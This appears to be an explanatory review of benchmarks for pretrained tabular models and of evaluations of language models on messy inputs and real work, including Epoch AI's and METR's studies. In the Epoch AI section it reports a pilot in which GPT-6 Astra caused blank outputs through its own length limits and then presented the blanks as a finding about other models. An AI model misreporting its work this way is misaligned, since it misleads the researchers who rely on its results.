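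Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes an added protection against extreme values. The network receives each number's rank within its column as well as its rescaled value. In the previous section's table of four loans, the ranks of the two middle incomes would stay a quarter of the scale apart even if the highest income rose to \$9 million.

### From a thousand rows to a million

The table shows the largest inputs for which Prior Labs recommends or has validated each main version.

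| Version | Date | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 (2,000 with up to 100,000 rows) |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

Increasing the number of rows is hard because the transformer compares every context row with every other. Going from a thousand rows to a million raises the number of pairs from a million to a trillion. TabPFN versions 2 to 2.6 also kept a separate vector for each small group of columns in every row, so the computation needed for these comparisons grew with the number of columns. TabPFN-3 first compresses each row into a single vector and then compares whole rows, which makes it up to 20 times faster than TabPFN-2.5. One pass over a million rows takes about 107 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor,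 and the network can store the results to reuse in later predictions.

### TabArena

TabArena is a benchmark of 51 datasets, which its organisers selected from 1,053 candidates and to which they keep adding new models. All the tasks suit random splits, and the largest has about 100,000 rows. TabArena ranks models by Elo ratings, as in chess. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

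The table gives the ratings Prior Labs published in September 2026, with the training time per 1,000 rows. "Tuned" models are averages of several versions with different settings.

| Model | Type | Elo | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | pretrained | 1,866 | 1.8 |
| TabFM, from Google | pretrained | 1,780 | 17.1 |
| EXAONE-Tabular | pretrained | 1,747 | 1.9 |
| RealMLP, tuned | ordinary network | 1,474 | 2,951 |
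| LightGBM, tuned | boosted trees | 1,404 | 417 |
| CatBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1,394 | 1,346 |
| XGBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1,352 | 693 |
| XGBoost, default | boosted trees | 1,203 | 1.9 |

TabPFN-3.5's lead of 462 Elo points over tuned LightGBM means it should win about 93% of their comparisons. Its lead over TabFM is within the margin of error. Elo doesn't measure the size of each win, and TabFM is slightly ahead on a measure that does. Switching to the best model for each dataset would reduce TabFM's error by 6.1% on average, compared with 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5.

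Prior Labs attributes most of that difference to two datasets on which the AUC is already above 0.997. This is plausible, because raising an AUC from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the remaining error, although few users would notice the improvement.

Prior Labs ran its own models for this comparison, and three of TabArena's four maintainers work for the company. But independent researchers have confirmed the main result. *TABRELIBENCH* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started from TabArena's datasets and added many others, for a total of 160 classification and 81 regression datasets. It compared pretrained models with XGBoost, RealMLP and an older Bayesian tree method called BART, using at most 5,000 training rows. All 11 pretrained classifiers had a better average rank for accuracy than every conventional method, and the nine pretrained regression models also outperformed the conventional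 ones. The pretrained models ranked in a different order than in TabArena, and LimiX-2 had the best average rank for accuracy.

### OmniTabBench

*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, April 2026), a much larger comparison, seems to contradict these results. It uses 3,030 datasets from public collections, screened with a language model and fixed rules. TabPFN v2 could handle 1,815 of them. Boosted trees performed best on 31.6% of those 1,815, ordinary networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%, so Jiang and colleagues concluded that no family dominates.

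But they represented each family by its best model on each dataset, and the eight models were three boosted-tree programs, four ordinary networks and TabPFN. If all eight were equally good, TabPFN would win one time in eight by luck. It won a third of the time, which is a strong result, and it also had the best average rank. The comparison used a version of TabPFN from early 2025, and none of the models were tuned.

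It also provides little evidence about how the models handle messy data, such as missing values and outliers, because for every model Jiang and colleagues filled gaps in numerical columns with the column average and cut off the highest and lowest 5% of values.

Jiang and colleagues also suggest choosing a model by a dataset's properties. TabPFN won on smaller tables (2,773 rows on average), ordinary networks won on larger ones, and boosted trees won on tables with more skewed columns. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, tested whether such properties predict the winner on TabArena. None of the hundreds of properties was reliably related to the gap between neural networks and trees. One was related to the gap between pretrained and conventional models, but it did not help predict the winner on datasets left out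 of the analysis. TabArena's 51 datasets may be too few to detect such patterns. Until someone finds a rule that works on new datasets, it is safer to try both pretrained and conventional models on the table in question.

### Grouped, temporal and large tables

TabArena's random splits are suitable for testing models that look for past frauds, but not models that have to block new ones. *Beyond IID* (June 2026) extended the comparison to grouped and temporal splits and to tables with up to a million training rows. It kept 142 datasets after a manual review of 1,128. Most of the rejected datasets were duplicates, did not represent a real application or had never been meant for prediction.

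One comparison covered three pretrained models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) and eight conventional ones. The conventional models could try up to 25 settings per dataset and average the best, while the pretrained models ran with default settings. Pretrained models did best on tables with up to 10,000 rows and on random splits. Tuned tree models and ordinary neural networks did better on grouped and large tables. Across 142 datasets, pretrained models did significantly better than the best conventional model on half, matched it on 20%, and did clearly worse on the remaining 42 (30%).

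Conventional models also led on the temporal tables, but 57% of those had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the other tables. When the researchers analysed all the properties together, only size and grouped splits were still significantly associated with worse relative performance by pretrained models. The conventional models' lead on temporal tables may therefore be mostly due to the tables' size.

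Size was a problem even for models that could process large tables. On the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 training rows, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 fell far behind the conventional models. Yet in Prior Labs' own test on 13 tables of 100,000 to a million rows, TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours. That test included no tuned ordinary networks and no tables with more than 200 columns. Prior Labs acknowledges that compressing each row into one vector can be a bottleneck when a table has many rows and many columns. This may partly explain the different results.

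Grouped splits are hard for pretrained networks for a different reason. Suppose a model has to work at a hospital that contributed no training data. A developer tuning boosted trees can hold out each training hospital in turn and choose the settings that work best on the held-out hospitals. A pretrained network with default settings skips this step. It takes in rows from all the training hospitals at once, and in most of the synthetic tables used to pretrain it, the context rows and the rows to be predicted came from the same source.

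### How much TabPFN-3.5 improved

For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs generated artificial tables in which the hidden rows belong to a different group from the context. On some grouped tasks, the company also gave the model a column identifying each row's group, which BeyondArena normally removes. The column probably helps because a thousand patients from one hospital are a weaker guide to a new hospital than a thousand patients from many.

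TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena. It matched the best conventional models on grouped and temporal tables with up to 100,000 rows, but tuned ordinary networks still led on the full grouped, temporal and large subsets.

The group column accounts for part of the improvement. On grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, adding it raised TabPFN-3.5's Elo from 1,240 to 1,288 and its rank from sixth to first. With large tables included, the rating rose from 1,187 to 1,267 and the rank from ninth to fourth. Prior Labs found no gain from adding the column to conventional models, but it tested only their default versions, so tuned versions might benefit.

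Prior Labs took part in both papers. *Beyond IID* found that the company's models lost on grouped and large tables, and four of the paper's ten authors worked for Prior Labs, so the criticism came partly from within the company. The September results need more caution because the company designed the new training tables with these known weaknesses in mind. A test by other researchers on unfamiliar grouped data would better show how far the improvement generalizes.

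### Business data at SAP

Public datasets may also differ from the tables companies use every day. Kim, Schambach and colleagues (2026) compared the two at SAP, a German maker of business software, in *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks*. They drew 2,000 prediction tasks from the company's internal collection, in areas such as manufacturing, sales and supply chains. They then removed tasks that a basic model solved almost perfectly and tasks on which it improved on a naive guess by less than 20%, leaving 557.

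Columns of text, categories or codes were the most common type in SAP's data, while public benchmarks are mostly numerical. SAP's columns were more repetitive, and its tasks had more classes, rarer classes and more drift between training and test data. Kim and colleagues also describe problems that no statistic measures. The material number 1000023 may mean a turbine for one customer and a cardboard box for another. A column called "Quantity" can mix pieces, tons and hours, and a missing value may appear as "00000000" instead of a blank.

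The ranking of models also changed. TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 did very well on 260 public tasks, but on SAP's tasks they fell behind a random forest with default settings. ConTextTab, which SAP researchers developed and pretrained on real tables, did well on SAP's tasks. It encodes text with a small language model.

These results are a reason not to rely on public rankings, but they don't show that pretrained models in general are unsuited to business data. Nobody outside SAP can check them, because the data are private. The models used default preprocessing, which puts models that don't handle text well at a disadvantage. TabPFN-2.5 also needed an add-on for tasks with more than ten classes, whereas TabPFN-3 handles up to 160. One of the study's two lead authors helped develop ConTextTab.

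The study removed tasks with weak signal, so it cannot show how the models compare when little is predictable. Any such filter also tends to favour methods similar to the one used to filter the tasks.

The newer models can do well on tables that contain text. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 leads on STRABLE, a public benchmark of 108 tables with names, addresses and other text, after a standard method converts the text into numbers based on word frequency. Codes that have meaning only inside one company are harder to handle, because neither word frequencies nor a language model can reveal what they stand for.

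### Probabilities and prediction intervals

A bank may need reliable probabilities as well as correct predictions. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. For numerical outcomes, a model can give a range, such as \$180,000 to \$220,000 for the price of a house, and its 90% ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues tested both properties in *TABRELIBENCH*. The pretrained regression models' 90% ranges contained close to 90% of the true values and were narrower than those of the conventional methods. XGBoost's ranges were the widest but still missed far more than 10% of the values.

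Coverage can be good overall but poor for one group. If the ranges contain the true price for 92.5% of ordinary houses and 80% of unusual ones, and a fifth of all houses are unusual, overall coverage is 90%. Zhao and colleagues therefore searched for the part of each dataset where coverage was worst. Every model had lower coverage there than overall, though the difference was small for TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and another pretrained model called Causilo. Nine methods for correcting the ranges after training did not consistently close the gap.

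Measures that improve accuracy may leave calibration unchanged. Averaging 32 passes of a pretrained model, rather than using one, raised the typical accuracy of all 11 classifiers but improved one measure of calibration for only five. In regression, a high $R^2$ did not indicate that the predicted ranges were reliable. The number of training rows per column was a better indicator. These results come from random splits, so calibration on shifted data could be much worse.

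### Detecting harmful shift

A bank may wait years to learn which of its new borrowers default, so it needs a way to detect falling accuracy in its predictions without knowing those outcomes. Simple monitors measure how much the inputs have changed, but many changes don't reduce accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues designed CALD, a monitor for pretrained tabular models, to respond mainly to those that do.

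CALD briefly retrains the network's output layers to give the right answers for a set of familiar rows with known outcomes and to contradict the network's original predictions for a new batch. If the new batch resembles the familiar rows, these two aims conflict and the loss on the familiar rows stays high. If the batch is very different, the network can do both and the loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when this loss is lower than in about 95% of trial runs with familiar batches.

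Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 14 datasets and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table covers the seven ordinary tabular datasets and the tumour slides from WILDS, whose images another network had converted into columns of numbers.

| Data | Change in accuracy | Alarms with TabPFN-2.5 | Alarms with TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest types | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |
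| Heart disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| Tumour slides | −8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| Income, US survey | −3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Hospital readmission | +2.3 | 92% | 100% |
| Income, older census data | +9.4 | 0% | 0% |

The alarms for bank marketing are defensible, since accuracy fell by almost enough to count as harmful. Those for hospital readmission are clearly false. Fifteen simpler monitors were worse overall at balancing the detection of harmful shifts against false alarms, and several raised alarms for nearly every change, harmful or not. But five of the seven harmful shifts involved pictures or text converted to numbers, so the study provides little evidence about harmful shifts in ordinary tables. The researchers also chose a setting for these results using data they knew had shifted, which a bank could not do. A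 fixed setting gave similar results on average.

Training on synthetic tables with shift has not removed the need for such monitors. Nguyen and colleagues also tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which is trained on synthetic tables generated from causal graphs that change over time. All seven harmful shifts remained harmful, and the model did worse on three of the image datasets.

CALD does not reliably detect concept shift. If a recession made the same kinds of borrowers default more often, the bank might get no warning until the defaults occurred.

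## From 2023: language models on messy inputs and real work

Language models learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. They can take more kinds of input than TabPFN, which needs rows and columns, or Whisper, which needs sound. From 2023, leading language models began to accept pictures as well as text, so one model can now work from an email, a scanned invoice, a spreadsheet and a photograph without a separate cleaning step for each task. Such a model splits a picture into patches, as a vision transformer does, and processes them in one sequence with short pieces of text. A table can be entered as text, cell by cell, or as a picture of the page.

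People use "messy" for both damaged inputs and vague or incomplete requests, though these require different abilities. A manager might send a language model a crooked scan of an invoice and a spreadsheet with dates in two formats, and ask, "Are we paying too much?" A careful reader can often work out the original content despite typing errors, poor scans and inconsistent tables. But careful reading can't supply a contract that nobody attached, or reveal whether "too much" means more than last year or more than competitors pay. The model has to look for the missing facts, ask, or make a sensible assumption and state it.

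RADAR, a 2025 benchmark, tests language models on tables with missing values, outliers and inconsistent formats. In an invented example, a column of patients' weights in kilograms reads 70, 82, blank, 165 and 64, and the question asks for the average. Counting the blank as zero gives 76, and skipping it gives 95. But 165 is probably a weight in pounds, equal to 75 kilograms, which would make the average of the four known weights 73. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to notice the problem with the fourth value when the question doesn't mention it.

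Models have changed too much since 2025 for RADAR's original scores to describe current ones. Two benchmarks from November 2026 test recent models, mostly with questions about pictures.

### Easy questions asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently language models answer questions that most people find easy. Examples include counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

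The Google team began with 321 such questions. Each had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to have answered each question wrong at least once in four tries. The team then wrote four variants of each question, changing names, clause order or layout but not the task, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. This produced 315 complete families.

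Four people attempted each original question without tools. The team dropped 64 families because fewer than three people solved the original question, and another 115 after an audit for ambiguous wording, faulty variants and wrong reference answers. It then dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, leaving four prompts per family and 544 in total.

The audit removed nearly half of the families it examined. A high rate is partly expected, because collecting questions that models fail also collects questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and a model fails all 20 of those and 5% of the other 980. It then fails 69 questions, and 29% of them have wrong keys, compared with 2% of all the candidates.

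For the exam itself, every model answered each prompt six times. If $c$ of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}},$$

which is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. Multiplying this number over the four prompts of a family gives the chance that all 16 tries succeed. The measure is strict. A model that makes a single mistake in its 24 answers to a family has an accuracy of 96% but a family score of only 33%.

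| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries on a prompt | All 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
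| Average of these five | 96.9% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small, cheap models such as Flash-Lite do far worse on this measure, which matters to a business that wants to process thousands of documents at low cost.

### Where the errors repeat

If each try succeeded independently with a probability of 97%, all 16 would succeed in $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, of families. The five leading models average 85.8%, so their errors must cluster, mostly within single prompts rather than in a few hard families. Independent tries would give four right answers to the same prompt 89% of the time ($0.97^4$), compared with an actual 95.5%. If success on each prompt were independent of the others, all four related prompts would succeed in $0.955^4$, or 83%, of families, which is close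 to the actual 85.8%.

A model that gets a question wrong tends to get it wrong again, yet usually answers similar versions of it correctly. Among the twelve best models, between 61% and 85% of the families of similar prompts with any failure had failures on only one prompt. Different companies' models often fail the same one. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same prompt. The models answered that prompt wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three in a combined 11 of 324.

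Asking again therefore helps little, at least for the best model. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy hardly rises when it gets four chances instead of one, because it fails about 2% of the prompts nearly every time. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability, since they succeed at least once in practically every family. This is too generous, because a model can fail one of a family's four prompts on every try and still succeed on another.

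A single person answered 90.8% of the final original questions correctly, fewer than the leading models. That figure somewhat overstates human accuracy because the team had kept only questions that at least three of four people solved, but people also had no calculators. Nobody tested whether a person who answers a question correctly once will do so 16 times.

People and models also make different mistakes. On the full set of candidate questions, people did best on pictures and worst on mathematics and logic, while models did best on mathematics and logic and worst on pictures. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, including misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounts (23%). A language model assigned these causes, but a second model from another company found nearly the same share of visual errors.

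More reasoning before answering helps mainly with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, much like the image networks that relied on familiar backgrounds.

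Partly hidden or overlapping objects played a role in 16% of the failed cases, but most of these prompts are not messy in the way a bad scan is. The exam also overstates how often models fail at everyday questions, because it includes only prompts that at least one model had already failed. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the prompts were not written around those models' particular mistakes. Outputs from evaluated models did inform the later audit and the choice of which variant to drop.

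### Two kinds of easy picture

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, report much lower scores on a benchmark built on a similar idea. Its 2,876 questions about pictures involve tasks such as counting objects, following lines through crossings and reading unclear labels. Three people had to answer each question correctly, the picture alone had to settle the answer, and the text of the question could not give it away. The researchers counted a question as solved if the model got it right in at least one of three tries.

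GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eight models, with 65.6% overall. It also had the highest score on counting, at 27.5%. In the category that covers reading text in images, the ability most relevant to scanned documents, it scored 58.0%, while the top model in that category scored 62.7%.

GPT-6 Astra solved 98.0% of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* within four tries, but it failed a third of the questions here. One likely cause is that Su and colleagues finished building the benchmark by removing questions that models already answered reliably. If a model could answer 950 of 1,000 questions, for example, and the curators deleted 855 of those 950 as too easy, it would then get 95 out of 145, or 66%. The real proportions may be very different, but a low score on a benchmark filtered this way is not an error rate for ordinary use. The comparison between categories is more useful and, like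 the Google study, shows that counting and locating objects are among the main weaknesses.

Scores on the benchmark have also risen rapidly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 10.7% on counting and 38.3% on recognising objects, colours and actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.5% and 66.7%. The filter may explain part of that gain, if older models helped decide which questions were too easy.

### Epoch AI's own work

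Questions with short answers don't test how models handle missing context and vague goals. To test this, the research organisation Epoch AI gave models its staff's regular work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier trial in which one researcher gave the best available agents some of his own tasks, and they failed all of them.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, extended the trial in October to six leading models and five categories of work, including planning research projects and graphic design. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. The researchers graded the results against lists of requirements that they would apply to a colleague's work. If a model met all the requirements for a task, Epoch could hand that task over to it.

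Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. If a human employee had submitted any of these pieces of work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back. The models may also have met the easier requirements, in which case 65% overstates how close they are to doing the work acceptably. For example, they proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

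In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' outputs so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the blanks as an important finding about those models, when they were a result of the length limit. Missing data in hospital records poses the same problem, because the gaps carry information about how the data was produced.

Fable 5.1 failed the design task for another reason. It had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at picking up a pattern from examples or exercising judgement.

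Long tasks would be difficult even if every step were fairly reliable. If a report depends on 20 independent steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, only 54% of its reports will be free of errors. A person then has to check every report, which removes much of the saving.

In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two newer models named in the title led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met the standard for employees.

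Epoch had already removed one task from the October test. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, so Epoch had partly automated that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a test informative but lowers the average score. The tasks and standards also come from a single organisation, whose staff did the grading.

### Task length and messiness

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, compares tasks by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length strongly predicted whether models succeeded. But METR noted in a 2025 post of the same name that the models of the time could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant, which takes little specialised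 skill, so length was not the only difficulty.

The paper therefore rated messiness separately. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, an appendix lists 16 factors that lower AI performance, including the possibility of irreversible mistakes and the use of limited resources. Both limit trial and error. An agent can fix and rerun a faulty program, for example, but it cannot unsend an email to a customer.

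Time horizons on software tasks have grown quickly. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, up from five for its predecessor, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's estimate was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

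The human times are noisy measurements too. METR averaged the successful attempts at each task and treated the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for error. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The effects differ because an error that doubles every task's recorded length also doubles every model's horizon, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks, for instance because METR gave the hard tasks to faster people, and the reanalysis could not test for that.

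In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the update. Progress continued on tasks that a program can check, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Even on this task, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

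### Horizons at work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's trend is badly misleading because real work is so much messier than benchmarks. Naam compared horizons at 80% success, estimated from METR's data and a general capability index, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models in September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies a horizon at work of about 12 minutes.

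A ratio of this size can arise without models being dozens of times less capable at work. Suppose a model's chance of completing a well-specified task that takes a person $t$ hours is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + t/16}.$$

The model's 50% horizon is 16 hours and its 80% horizon is four hours. Suppose that 15% of the tasks it gets at work are impossible, whatever their length, because the request omits a password or an essential fact. Its success rate on tasks of length $t$ then falls from $p(t)$ to $0.85\,p(t)$, and its 80% horizon falls to one hour. If 20% are impossible, no task is short enough for an 80% success rate, so the 80% horizon falls to zero.

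Naam lists among the objections to the comparison that some tasks are impossible. The problem is still real, since a manager gets no answer either way. But a short horizon at work may reflect bad requests as much as a weak model, and better instructions or access to more files could lengthen it considerably.

OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check. People disagree on how to interpret the difference, according to Newsroom America. The models' time horizon on the employees' tasks lengthened between June and October, but Naam reports that it grew far more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

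### Whether the gap is closing

The gap may persist because much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. If so, each generation of models will improve more on clean tasks than on messy ones.

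But models have also been improving at messy tasks. On the Google exam, Claude Fable's family score rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's horizon on its employees' real tasks has grown, though slowly, and Epoch has partly automated a task its staff used to do.

Both accounts can be correct, because they measure the gap differently. If a model's horizon grows from one hour to 16 hours on benchmarks and from five minutes to 20 minutes at work, its horizon at work has quadrupled, but the ratio between the two horizons has also grown, from 12 to 48. Naam's evidence is about the ratio, so it is little help in predicting whether models will remain unable to do messy work.

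The evidence suggests that the gap is shrinking for damaged or confusing inputs, though most slowly in visual perception. The evidence is weaker for tasks that involve vague goals and judgement. METR's grades for evaluation design have risen, but from a very low level, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Benchmarks that discard solved tasks cannot show whether the gap is shrinking, because some gap will always remain on the tasks they keep. Giving each new generation of models the same set of messy assignments would be a better test. OpenAI's figures come closest to this, but its staff choose what to delegate. They may give better models harder work, which would hide progress, or learn to write clearer requests, which would exaggerate it.
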